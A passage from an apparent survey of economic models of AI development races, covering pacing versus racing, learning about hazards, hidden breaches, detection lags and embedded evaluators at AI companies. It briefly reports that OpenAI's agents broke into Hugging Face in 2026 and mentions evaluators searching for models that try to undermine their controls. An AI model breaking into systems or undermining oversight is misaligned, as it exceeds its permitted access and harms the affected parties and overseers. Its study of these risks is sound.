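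Firms' beliefs about the hazard affect whether they race or pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, two firms are level, and pacing together at the safety threshold is worth 0.4 to each per unit of current profit. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, racing forever is worth 0.29 when the hazard is 1.5 and 0.45 when it is 0.2. Firms that don't know which of these hazards they face therefore prefer racing if they put less than a 32 percent chance on the high one.

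Suppose both firms start with a belief of 40 percent. They would rather pace together, but each expects the other to race, so both race. After about fifteen months without a disaster, their belief falls below 32 percent, and they would then prefer racing to joint pacing even if safety research had caught up in the meantime. If they had both paced at the threshold instead, they would have faced no hazard and learned nothing about it, so their belief would still be 40 percent.

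Developers that learn from periods without accidents become more confident and put less effort into safety, even when the danger is real. Their confidence is justified if the hazard is low, but they can't tell whether it is from the lack of accidents alone.

### Learning to make the technology safe

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, is about learning to reduce a danger everyone already understands. Two states race to deploy a risky technology. Each has one of three levels of knowledge, has some chance of moving up a level in every period, and can see the other's level. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level has mastered the technology and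 can deploy it without risk.

A disaster ends the race, and both states lose 1. If a state wins safely, it loses nothing and its rival loses e, the enmity between them, which is less than 1.

Suppose both states are at the second level and plan to wait until one of them masters the technology. Each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to lose e/2. One state then considers deploying the weaker version once. This attempt would end the race with probability p, which includes a probability d of disaster. Ending the race spares the state its expected loss of e/2, a gain of p × e/2, but it also adds an expected cost of d. The state therefore deploys if

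e × p > 2d

With a 1 percent risk of disaster and a 50 percent chance of ending the race, a state deploys instead of waiting once e exceeds 0.04, meaning that losing the race is more than 4 percent as bad as a disaster. How long mastery would take doesn't matter here because the states don't discount the future. If they did, they would deploy sooner.

A state that is behind faces a harder choice, because it has only one version to deploy and doesn't yet understand it well. In one of the draft's examples, deploying that version carries an 11 percent risk of disaster. If the state caught up, it could deploy something equally powerful with a 1 percent risk. A laggard deploys anyway if it is hostile enough and its technology has a decent chance of working. The leader may then deploy sooner too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. A race like this therefore becomes safer when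 the laggard catches up.

If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits. If it catches up, the race becomes more dangerous, because both states deploy once they are level. At very low enmity, both wait until one has mastered the technology, and the risk is zero.

Progress on safety can also make the race more dangerous. In another example, enmity is 0.3, and one state is at the second level of knowledge while the other is at the first. A second-level version ends the race 95 percent of the time, and a first-level version ends it half the time. A state that deploys a version one level below its knowledge runs a 5 percent risk of disaster. Each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level in each period.

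If deploying the most powerful available version carries a 22 percent risk, neither state deploys while one is behind. If the state that is behind catches up, both deploy the weaker version. With these numbers, the overall chance of disaster is about 4 percent. If safety research cuts the 22 percent risk to 16 percent, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once, and the overall chance of disaster rises to about 17 percent. Even if research cut the risk to 5 percent, the overall chance of disaster would be about 5 percent, slightly higher than the original 4 percent.

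The prospect of mastering a technology encourages states to wait, but partial progress can make a dangerous version tolerable enough to use. Stafford and his co-authors call this second effect risk compensation. They suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back incremental safety results until they have found a larger improvement, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying their most powerful versions. In that case, making those versions safer lowers the overall risk.

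When the model has more than one equilibrium, these results describe the one with the lowest risk, so they are a best case. In the model, the states also know the risk of each version exactly. A state that underestimated the risk would deploy earlier than the model predicts.

### Letting a rival go first

A developer can also learn from what happens to someone else. Economists call this strategic experimentation. Several players each decide whether to try an uncertain option, and everyone sees the results. Each player is tempted to wait for the others, because whoever tries the option bears the downside while everyone gets the information.

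Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris (1999) identified this temptation to free-ride and a weaker force in the other direction. A player may experiment now because good news would encourage others to experiment later, and the player would benefit from what they found. Godfrey Keller, Sven Rady and Martin Cripps (2005) studied a version in which a good option produces a success at a random time and a bad option never does. They found that free-riding leads players to experiment too little when their strategies depend only on their current beliefs.

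In Keller and Rady's *Breakdowns* (2015), players get bad news when their new equipment fails. The failure rate is either high or low, and they don't know which. As in the hazard example above, they grow more confident the longer they go without a failure. Here, though, they survive failures, and each one makes them more pessimistic.

Free-riding on a rival's experiment makes sense only if the rival bears most of the harm. If a failed release would destroy everyone, a developer that holds back is exposed to the same disaster as its rival, and it gets the information only if nothing goes wrong. The free-riding argument therefore applies better to ordinary product failures than to catastrophes.

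Choi and colleagues model a race with free-riding. Two companies each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it first and decide later. A company that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later, for example because it has collected data from its users. The systems may share flaws because the companies build them in similar ways, so a company that waits can learn about its own system by watching its rival's.

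Suppose the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 60 percent. A safe system serving the whole market earns 1 per period, and an unsafe one costs its owner 1. Choi and colleagues' formulas then give these expected profits over the two periods:

| | First mover keeps 60% of the market, tests catch 80% of unsafe systems | First mover keeps 90% of the market, tests catch 90% of unsafe systems |
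|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 0.10 each | 0.10 each |
| Only one releases now | 0.04 for it, 0.16 for its rival | 0.16 for it, 0.04 for its rival |
| Both wait | 0.09 each | 0.14 each |

In the first case, each company earns more by waiting, whatever the other does, because it would rather let its rival test the risk. Both wait and earn 0.09, although they would earn 0.10 if both released. In the second case, a first mover keeps so much of the market that each company earns more by releasing, whatever the other does. Both release and earn 0.10, although they would earn 0.14 if both waited. Both cases are prisoner's dilemmas, but only the second is a race to the bottom.

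More generally, when the liability for an accident equals the profit from a safe system and both periods count equally, the timing of release depends on how likely the system is to be unsafe. When that probability is just above 50 percent, companies tend to release earlier than would maximize their joint profit. At higher probabilities, they tend to release too late, and above about 73 percent, both hold back, which is also best for them jointly.

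Similarity between systems can also make companies less cautious. Suppose tests are perfect, the chance of an unsafe system is 55 percent and a first mover keeps 90 percent of the market. A company that releases alone expects to lose 0.10 in the first period. If the two systems' risks are unrelated, the larger market share it gains is worth 0.08, so it won't go first. If the systems are identical, a company with a safe system always faces a rival later, so the larger share is worth 0.18 and the company releases.

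If the risks are unrelated, both companies may still release early because each expects the other to and fears missing out. When both release, they split the market and the first-period loss, so each loses only 0.05, and a gain of 0.08 is enough to justify releasing. Both would still earn more if they both waited.

The chance to learn raises safety effort when tests are informative or when companies can watch each other cheaply, but a strong first-mover advantage can cancel this effect. Choi and colleagues also find that when the harm to the public is very large and both periods count about equally, society does best if neither company releases early. A delay that reduces the companies' profits may then be good for everyone else. The companies in their model choose only when to release, so the model can't show whether learning would lead them to spend more on safety research.

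### Adopting a technology while learning about its harms

When a company releases an AI system, the system has only begun to spread through the economy. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast society should adopt a new technology whose harms it is still learning about. The new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but the technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back to the old one.

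As in the hazard example, every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen, and assume that it would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology would be unable to go back. After a disaster, the yearly damage would be between one and five times what the affected sectors produce with the technology. The old technology improves by 2 percent a year. Their formulas give the following path for a society that weighs all the harm:

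| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still to come | Sectors that should have adopted, if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors that should have adopted, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Adoption should be slow for decades and then speed up. In the long run, it should also be slower for a technology that improves faster, because its harmful uses do more damage as it becomes more powerful, and a society expecting rapid growth loses relatively little by waiting a few more years. This holds when the damage is larger than the technology's benefit. When the damage is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

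Learning makes society more cautious at first, because waiting for more evidence can keep it from being locked into a harmful technology. Society then becomes less cautious as years pass without harm. Firms go through the same stages too quickly because they don't bear all of the harm. In one example, the harm equals four times output, but the firm responsible bears only half of it. With the slower-growing technology, full adoption then comes after about 31 years instead of 43. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxing early use, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

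Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't include a race, and years without a disaster are equally informative whether many sectors have adopted the technology or none have. A pause therefore still produces evidence, and nobody gains by letting others go first. In the pacing example, by contrast, two firms that stayed at the safety threshold learned nothing about the hazard above it. A pause in AI development would therefore teach something only if people can detect the danger before developers build more capable systems. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is in wide use. But they accept that early adoption might speed up learning, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first.

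The economist Joshua Gans (2024) also studies how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. According to Choi and colleagues, he finds that whether delay is best depends on how people learn about the harms and whether they can reverse them.

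## Whether developers adjust to each other's progress

A developer can respond to a rival only if it observes the rival's progress and can still change its own plans. An open-loop strategy does not respond to what the rival does, while a Markov strategy adjusts to the state of the race. Economists have compared the two since the early 1980s, at first in models of patent races. Those models include no shared danger, but they show when a rival's progress gives a firm a reason to change its plans.

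### When a rival's progress doesn't matter

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) models firms competing for a patent. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to add to its knowledge, and working twice as fast costs four times as much. Firms can base their plans on how much every firm already knows, but in equilibrium their effort depends only on the date.

This follows from her assumption that each new unit of knowledge is equally likely to complete the invention, however much the firm already has. A firm that has worked for ten years without success is therefore no closer than one that started yesterday, so no firm is ever ahead and rivals have no progress to respond to. Firms do respond to the number of rivals. When the winner takes everything and the race has no deadline, adding a third competitor raises each firm's effort by a fifth.

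Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, criticised another of Reinganum's assumptions, that firms discount their costs but not the prize. When he changed it and made the race long, the equilibrium matched a special case of an earlier, much simpler model by Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, in which each firm picks one level of effort for the whole race. A one-shot model therefore gives the same equilibrium for a race like this.

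More generally, a race model gives the same answer whether firms fix their plans in advance or respond to each other if a rival's position wouldn't change a firm's best choice, or if firms can't see that position until the race is over. Reinganum notes that her result won't carry over to other assumptions about discovery. Her result fits AI development poorly, because developers build each model on what they learned from the last, and a developer with a better model is closer to building the next one.

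### Head starts and discouraged laggards

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies races in which a firm's chance of success rises the longer it has worked. Two firms compete for a patent that is valuable enough for one of them to make a profit, but not both, and one firm starts slightly earlier.

If both firms stayed in from the start, both would expect to lose money. But each would eventually gain enough experience that continuing would be profitable even against a rival. The late starter knows that the firm with the head start will reach that point first, so it drops out immediately, however small the head start is.

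Open-loop plans also allow the opposite result. If the late starter could commit to research no matter what, the early starter's best reply would be to quit. Subgame perfection rules this out, because the late starter wouldn't want to carry out its plan if the early starter stayed in.

A firm that is behind keeps competing if it has some hope of taking the lead. It might get lucky and finish an early stage of the research first, or catch up before the leader notices. In one example of catching up unnoticed, firms compete for a patent worth 20 and see each other's moves only afterwards. They can move one step at a cost of 1 or two steps at a cost of 3. Firms that are level near the end both take two steps at once. If the leader has three steps left and the follower four, the follower gives up with a probability of 8/9. A follower two steps behind always gives up.

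Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. In their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), luck keeps both players in the race, but the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, reached the same conclusion for a race with two stages. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found some support for it in the laboratory, where players put in the most effort on average when they were tied.

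If AI developers behaved like this, the race would be most dangerous when they were level and less dangerous once one had a clear lead. But firms would also have a reason to sprint early, since one that got ahead could expect its rival to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, by contrast, a follower has no reason to give up, because development costs it nothing and it earns a profit even if it never comes first.

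### Laggards that fight back

In real races, developers that fall behind don't always give up. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives the example of the Human Genome Project, which had planned to finish in 2005. After the company Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998, the project moved its target to 2003 and greatly sped up its work during 1999. Similarly, when a small rival unveiled a very low-power chip in 2000, Intel promised to match it the following year.

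In Doraszelski's model, a firm's chance of discovery depends on its current effort and the knowledge it has built up. A leader with a lot of knowledge can ease off because that knowledge still raises its chance of discovery, so the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Reinganum's race is the special case in which past effort does not affect a firm's current chance of discovery.

A firm in this model also reacts to its rival's knowledge, aggressively if its own stock of knowledge is large and submissively if it is small. But Doraszelski's simulations suggest that a firm's own stock matters more than these reactions. A laggard that speeds up may therefore be responding to its own shortage of knowledge rather than to the leader. The genome case is better evidence of a response, because the project changed its schedule after a new rival appeared.

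### What a response is worth when danger is shared

Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how much responses matter for restraint. Suppose two firms are level at the safety threshold, and the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leading firm is above it. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β), so each firm's future profits are worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

per unit of current profit. Now suppose one of them races while the other paces whatever happens. The racing firm's profit grows at α − gβ, but it faces the hazard, so its future profits are worth

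1/(r + λ − α + gβ)

Pacing is at least as good when r − g(α − β) ≤ r + λ − α + gβ, which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − g)α. Allowing short sprints doesn't change this condition, because each unit of time above the threshold raises a firm's capability by at most 1 − g, which adds at most (1 − g)α to the logarithm of its profit, and adds λ to its accumulated hazard.

If the rival responds to a breach by racing, the breaching firm's profit grows at a rate of only α − β. Racing is then worth 1/(r + λ − α + β), and pacing is at least as good when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

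With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, pacing needs a hazard of 1.0 against a rival that never responds and only 0.5 against one that does. These are the two cutoffs from the earlier comparison of racing and pacing, and the payoffs on either side of them are:

| Hazard | Both pace | One races, the other keeps pacing | One races, the other answers by racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
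| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

At a hazard of 0.7, a firm keeps to the safe pace only if it expects its rival to react. The cutoffs with and without a reaction differ by the growth a firm loses when it abandons that pace and its rival reacts, so if rivals didn't reduce each other's profits, the reaction would make no difference.

When the hazard is above 1.0, firms don't need to watch each other to keep pacing, because two firms that plan to pace have no reason to depart from their plans. But fixed plans can also lock both firms into racing, however high the hazard is. If a firm's rival will race regardless, the danger depends on the rival's capability, and slowing down doesn't reduce it. At a hazard of 10, which would mean an 86 percent chance of disaster within a year if the unit of time is five years, racing alongside such a rival is worth 0.083 and pausing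 is worth 0.071. Each firm would get 0.40 if both had planned to pace.

When developers can respond to each other's progress, pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger. When danger is above 1.0, responding also means that always racing is no longer an equilibrium, as the earlier results showed.

### When responses make things worse

Arms races show the same benefit. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of Competitive Arms Accumulation* (van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, 1990) models two countries that give up consumption to build weapons. Each country's security depends on its lead, so if both build equally, neither is safer and both are poorer. The countries end up with more weapons and lower welfare when they follow fixed plans than when each can see and respond to the other's arsenal.

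In the 1987 working paper, van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw explain this by what a country expects to gain from one more weapon. If its rival follows a fixed plan, the extra lead lasts until the weapon wears out. But a rival that is watching will feel less secure and build more, so the country expects to gain less from building the weapon.

In their formulas, this reaction has the same effect as extra wear. Suppose countries discount the future at 5 percent a year, weapons wear out at 5 percent a year, and each country builds an extra 0.1 weapons a year for every weapon by which it trails. If weapons spending has no value apart from security, arsenals are half as large when countries respond to each other as when they follow fixed plans, because the ratio is (0.05 + 0.05) to (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1). If each extra weapon of lead adds the same amount of security, however far ahead or behind a country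 is, neither country has a reason to react to the gap, and arsenals are the same size under responses and fixed plans.

In a pollution game, the ranking can reverse. Suppose two countries each gain 10E − E²/2 a year from emitting E units of a pollutant, and the accumulated stock Z costs each of them 0.0075Z² a year. The stock decays by 5 percent a year, and both countries discount at 5 percent. Under fixed plans, the stock settles at about 57. If each country instead cuts its emissions in proportion to any increase in the stock, and expects the other to do the same, the stock settles at 80. The stock that is best for the two countries together is about 31.

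In this equilibrium, a country that pollutes more expects the other to pollute less, so the other country bears part of the clean-up cost. The game has other equilibria with more complicated responses, some of which can lead to less pollution.

In the arms model, building weapons provokes the rival, while in the pollution model, polluting makes the rival hold back. Rivals in an AI race could respond either way. If a developer expects racing to provoke its rivals into racing too, it has less reason to start. But if it expects a cautious rival to slow down to keep the total risk tolerable, or a discouraged one to give up, it has more reason to race. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out the cautious rival, because a follower in that model can't reduce the danger by slowing down.

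### Contracts and releases

AI development has features of both descriptions. Companies contract for chips, electricity and data centres years in advance, so they can't quickly expand when a rival pulls ahead or easily cancel when one slows down. Leaving chips idle also loses money. Over two or three years, a developer's total computing power therefore looks much like an open-loop plan.

But a developer whose contracts fix its total computing power can still move chips from training a larger model to serving customers or testing for safety, and can bring a release forward or delay it. In the pacing model, such contracts limit a firm's top speed but leave it free to go slower. Gan's assumption that each laboratory keeps the same share of its computing power on capability research for a whole race is therefore hard to defend, even for a company whose total is fixed.

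The Markov description seems to fit releases and the use of computing power better, and the choice between racing and pacing is mostly about those. The contracts still matter. A company that has promised large payments needs revenue to meet them, so it may be unwilling to slow down even if it can.

Release dates alone can't show whether developers respond to each other. Companies that release models within a few weeks of each other may be doing so, or they may all have received the same new chips at about the same time. A rival's unexpected advance or setback is more informative, because a developer that responds to rivals should then change how it divides its computing power or how long it tests before release, while one on a fixed plan should not. To check this, researchers would need the companies' internal schedules and allocations from before and after the surprise. They would also have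 to allow for changes in the developer's own position, since laggards in Doraszelski's model speed up even without reacting much to their rivals.

Evidence that followers speed up would show that developers respond to each other's progress, but not that they can restrain each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower races to catch up whether the two firms are headed for joint pacing or joint racing. The two cases differ in what happens after it catches up, so it would be revealing to see what a developer does after drawing level with a leader that has slowed down.

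## How quickly a rival's slowdown or breach is seen

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing results assume that each firm sees its rival's progress at once. In practice, companies see only what their rivals release or choose to disclose. Restraint can then fail if a developer races in secret while appearing to hold back, or if it slows down but its rivals don't notice and keep racing.

### A hidden breach

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study secret racing by adding a deployment lag, L, to their model. A firm's new system stays internal for L units of time, during which it earns nothing and creates no danger. Each firm knows its own current progress but sees its rival's only as it was L units of time ago.

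Both firms start out pacing and follow a grim trigger based on what they can see of each other. Suppose one firm starts racing today. Its rival notices only when the first of the faster models comes out, L later. The rival then starts racing too, but its own faster models take another L to reach the market. In the meantime the cheater's products pull ahead by (1 − g)L. The lead then stays at that size because both firms are racing at the same top speed.

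Take the earlier values of α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard of 0.75 whenever the leading released model is above the safety threshold. Joint pacing is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit. Cheating would be worth 0.4444 if the rival never reacted and 0.3636 if it reacted at once. With a lag of L, the value lies between the two:

B(L) = 0.4444 − 0.0808 × exp(−2.25L)

Pacing can be sustained if B(L) is at most 0.40. This requires exp(−2.25L) to be at least 0.55, so L can be at most about 0.27, measured in units of the time racing takes to add one unit of capability. At that limit, the cheater gains a permanent lead of 0.13 and earns about 1.5 times as much as its rival.

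The same formula gives the longest lag that pacing can survive at other hazards:

| Hazard per unit of time | Longest lag | If a unit is five years | If a unit is one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5 months | 1 month |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 16 months | 3 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 3 years | 7 months |
| 1.0 or more | Any | Any | Any |

In the last column, everything in the example happens five times as fast, including discounting and safety research. Restraint can hold with longer lags when the danger is greater, because a cheater is exposed to the hazard for as long as it keeps its lead. The lag matters only between the earlier cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.0. Even a short lag doesn't guarantee restraint, since joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

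The model assumes that an internal system is harmless and useless until its release, but real internal systems can do harm and be useful before then. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught such an incident, because it arose much earlier in development. If the danger begins during development, a cheater takes on the risk before it gains anything, which makes cheating less tempting. But internal models also help build their successors, so a cheater's lead could grow faster during the lag before rivals notice, and pacing would then hold only if that lag were shorter.

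### An unnoticed slowdown

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that each develop at full speed until deciding to stop. A firm that stops can't start again. It keeps earning money from its existing technology, but the hazard continues until its rival stops too.

As the earlier four-year example illustrated, if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the technology never passes a ceiling, the level at which a firm would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. The technology also always reaches at least a floor, the level it would reach if one firm had the market to itself from the start. Within these limits, either one firm stops before the other, or both stop together at the ceiling.

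For example, suppose a firm's progress raises the value of its products at a rate of 30 percent a year and, when the firms are level, its market share at a rate of 50 percent a year. The hazard of disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 40 percent a year. The ceiling comes when the hazard reaches 0.8, after about 3.5 years, and the floor comes after about 1.9 years. The chance that a disaster has happened is 78 percent by the ceiling and 44 percent by the floor. Even when these firms observe each other perfectly, then, they stop racing only after running a large risk of disaster.

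Fudenberg and Koh then assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay. The news proves that the rival has stopped, but not when it stopped. Until it arrives, a firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing. The delay hurts the firm that stops first, because its rival keeps taking its customers and the hazard continues.

In their numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 and its rival's progress lowers it at 0.25, with a discount rate of 0.1 and a constant hazard of 1. The hazard already exceeds the gain from further development, so both firms would do best to stop together at once. The table gives payoffs per unit of current profit, assuming that the rival races until it learns of the stop:

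| Average time until the rival learns of the stop | Stop first | Both race forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Once the average delay passes 15 months, neither firm gains by stopping alone, so racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes an eventual disaster certain. It is the worst of several equilibria, and in some of the others both firms stop. The longest average delay at which a firm still gains by stopping first is (λ − α + β)/(rα). This is 15 months with the pacing example's profit and discount rates (α = 40, β = 20 and r = 60 percent a year) and a hazard of λ = 0.5 a year. As with a hidden breach, greater danger lengthens the limit. Impatience shortens it, because the reward for stopping first comes later.

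When news travels faster than this, both firms in the example eventually stop in every equilibrium, provided each is sure the other is rational. But each would rather stop second. If the average delay is 0.1, a firm that stops first gets 8.9, while one that races until it learns its rival has stopped gets 9.5. Both may therefore continue past the ceiling, each hoping the other will stop first, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

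But each unit of time in which both firms continue costs each of them about 7.5, so holding out for an advantage of 0.6 is worthwhile only if the rival is likely to stop within about 0.1 units, or roughly one average delay. Fudenberg and Koh prove a similar result for a wider class of races, in which the hazard stays bounded and a racing rival always reduces a firm's profit. If news arrives fast enough, the expected overshoot past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the average delay.

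In practice, a slowdown is probably harder to see than a breach, because a breach eventually produces a stronger product. A developer that stopped its research today could keep releasing models it had already built, and a long gap between releases could result from either restraint or a secret project.

### How long models stay internal

Companies often use new models internally long before releasing them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. In the breach example with a hazard of 0.75, a seven-month delay is well within the limit if one unit of time is five years, but more than twice the limit if it is one year.

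Outside reviews take time too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk from models that automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models as of 15 July and came out 16 weeks later, on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Rivals could read Anthropic's own report in August but had to wait until November for an independent opinion.

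Released models can also understate a company's speed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period. This was higher than the 1.7 given earlier in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included unreleased models. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

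Rivals can't check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

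The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models need much less information than this. They need to know how far a rival has got, but not its methods. Anthropic let METR publish its overall estimate of speed, so a company can apparently report its pace without revealing its methods, though its rivals must then trust the evaluator.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten or remove the lag. These are outsiders who work inside a company and follow its internal research. A firm could gain by committing to having one, because a rival that can see its progress has less reason to fear a secret sprint. In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators as a first step towards pacing, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would have them too.

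Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a six-member METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, with company laptops, office space and internal tools. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can publish its assessments without approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified. METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

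Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors have legal authority, while METR works at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. It involves four outside organisations and has tighter limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help monitor training.

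Critics quickly objected that this was less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and can't read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff can freely interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the pledge. He quotes Apollo's rule that it can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

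By the end of November, both companies had let outsiders in, but mostly to look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't tell from a report of well-behaved models whether OpenAI was speeding up. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is closer to what a rival would need, though METR produced it under an arrangement separate from the embedded programme.

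METR now works inside both companies, so it could in principle tell each whether the other had kept to an agreed pace without passing on any secrets. But the two companies have given it different tasks, and checking the pace would require regular, comparable measurements at both. It would also require them at every other developer close to the frontier, because a company outside the scheme could race in secret while the others watched each other.

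### Between states

Fudenberg and Koh wrote both models with firms in mind, although they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A government can order inspections of companies at home, but it needs a rival's consent to send evaluators into that country's laboratories, and states that regard AI as a military asset have reason to refuse.

Satellite images can show a large data centre being built, so a state would struggle to hide a breach that depended on a big expansion of computing power. It would be much harder to tell from outside whether an existing data centre was training a new model or serving customers. A state could therefore race unnoticed using the chips it already had. It could also stop training and fail to convince anyone, because its data centres would still be drawing power.

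Such errors can last for years. In the missile race after 1957, Americans feared a large Soviet lead until 1961, when satellite photographs helped to dispel the fear. Proposals to enforce restraint by threatening to sabotage a rival's data centres face the same difficulty, because the threat deters secret racing only if the side making it is likely to discover the racing in time.

### Measuring the lag

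For a hidden breach, the relevant delay is the time between a company reaching a new capability level internally and its rivals learning of it. Embedded evaluators could record both dates for each major AI model and publish the gap without describing the model. The limits in the race models also depend on how much profit a month of hidden progress brings, which economists could estimate from how customers switch companies after a surprise release.

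A slowdown needs a different test, because METR's work suggests that speed is hard to measure even from inside a company. After eleven weeks of access, METR concluded that Anthropic was moving at about twice its former speed, but that the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Racing is exactly twice as fast as pacing in the pacing example, so an evaluator with that much uncertainty could easily mistake one for the other. A complete halt to training would be easier to confirm.

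A company could test how well evaluators detect slowdowns by using past cases in which it paused a training run or moved computing power from research to serving customers. It could give evaluators its records without telling them when these changes happened, then measure how long after each change they would have noticed it and how often they reported a change that never happened. Repeating the test with only the information available to a rival would show how much access to the company's records helps.

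A lag of under a month would be short enough for pacing to survive in every row of the breach table that has a limit, whether a unit is one year or five. At four months, about as long as METR's review took, pacing survives in all of those rows if a unit is five years, but only in those with a hazard of about 0.8 or higher if a unit is one year. If the measured lag were four months, whether pacing survives would remain unsettled until developers agreed on how dangerous the technology is.

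## Whether warning shots change behaviour

After a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event, developers who disagree about how dangerous their technology is might come closer to agreement. The event is evidence of high danger if it is more likely when the danger is high than when it is low. But a developer can become more worried and still expect its rivals to race, so it won't always slow down.

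### What one accident shows

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the danger is high. In each round, a serious accident has a 40 percent chance of happening if the danger is high and a 10 percent chance if it is low. After one accident, Bayes' rule raises the developer's belief to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 63 percent

A round without an accident lowers it to

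(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 22 percent

The developer estimates that an accident will happen in only 19 percent of rounds. Most rounds therefore make it slightly more confident, and an occasional accident makes it much more worried.

The strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier an accident is when the danger is high than when it is low. If accidents happened 30 percent of the time even when the danger was low, one accident would raise the belief only from 30 to 36 percent. The effect also depends on a developer's initial belief. The accident that raised the first developer's belief from 30 to 63 percent would raise a rival's from 5 to only 17 percent. Both would be more worried, but the gap between them would have grown from 25 points to 46.

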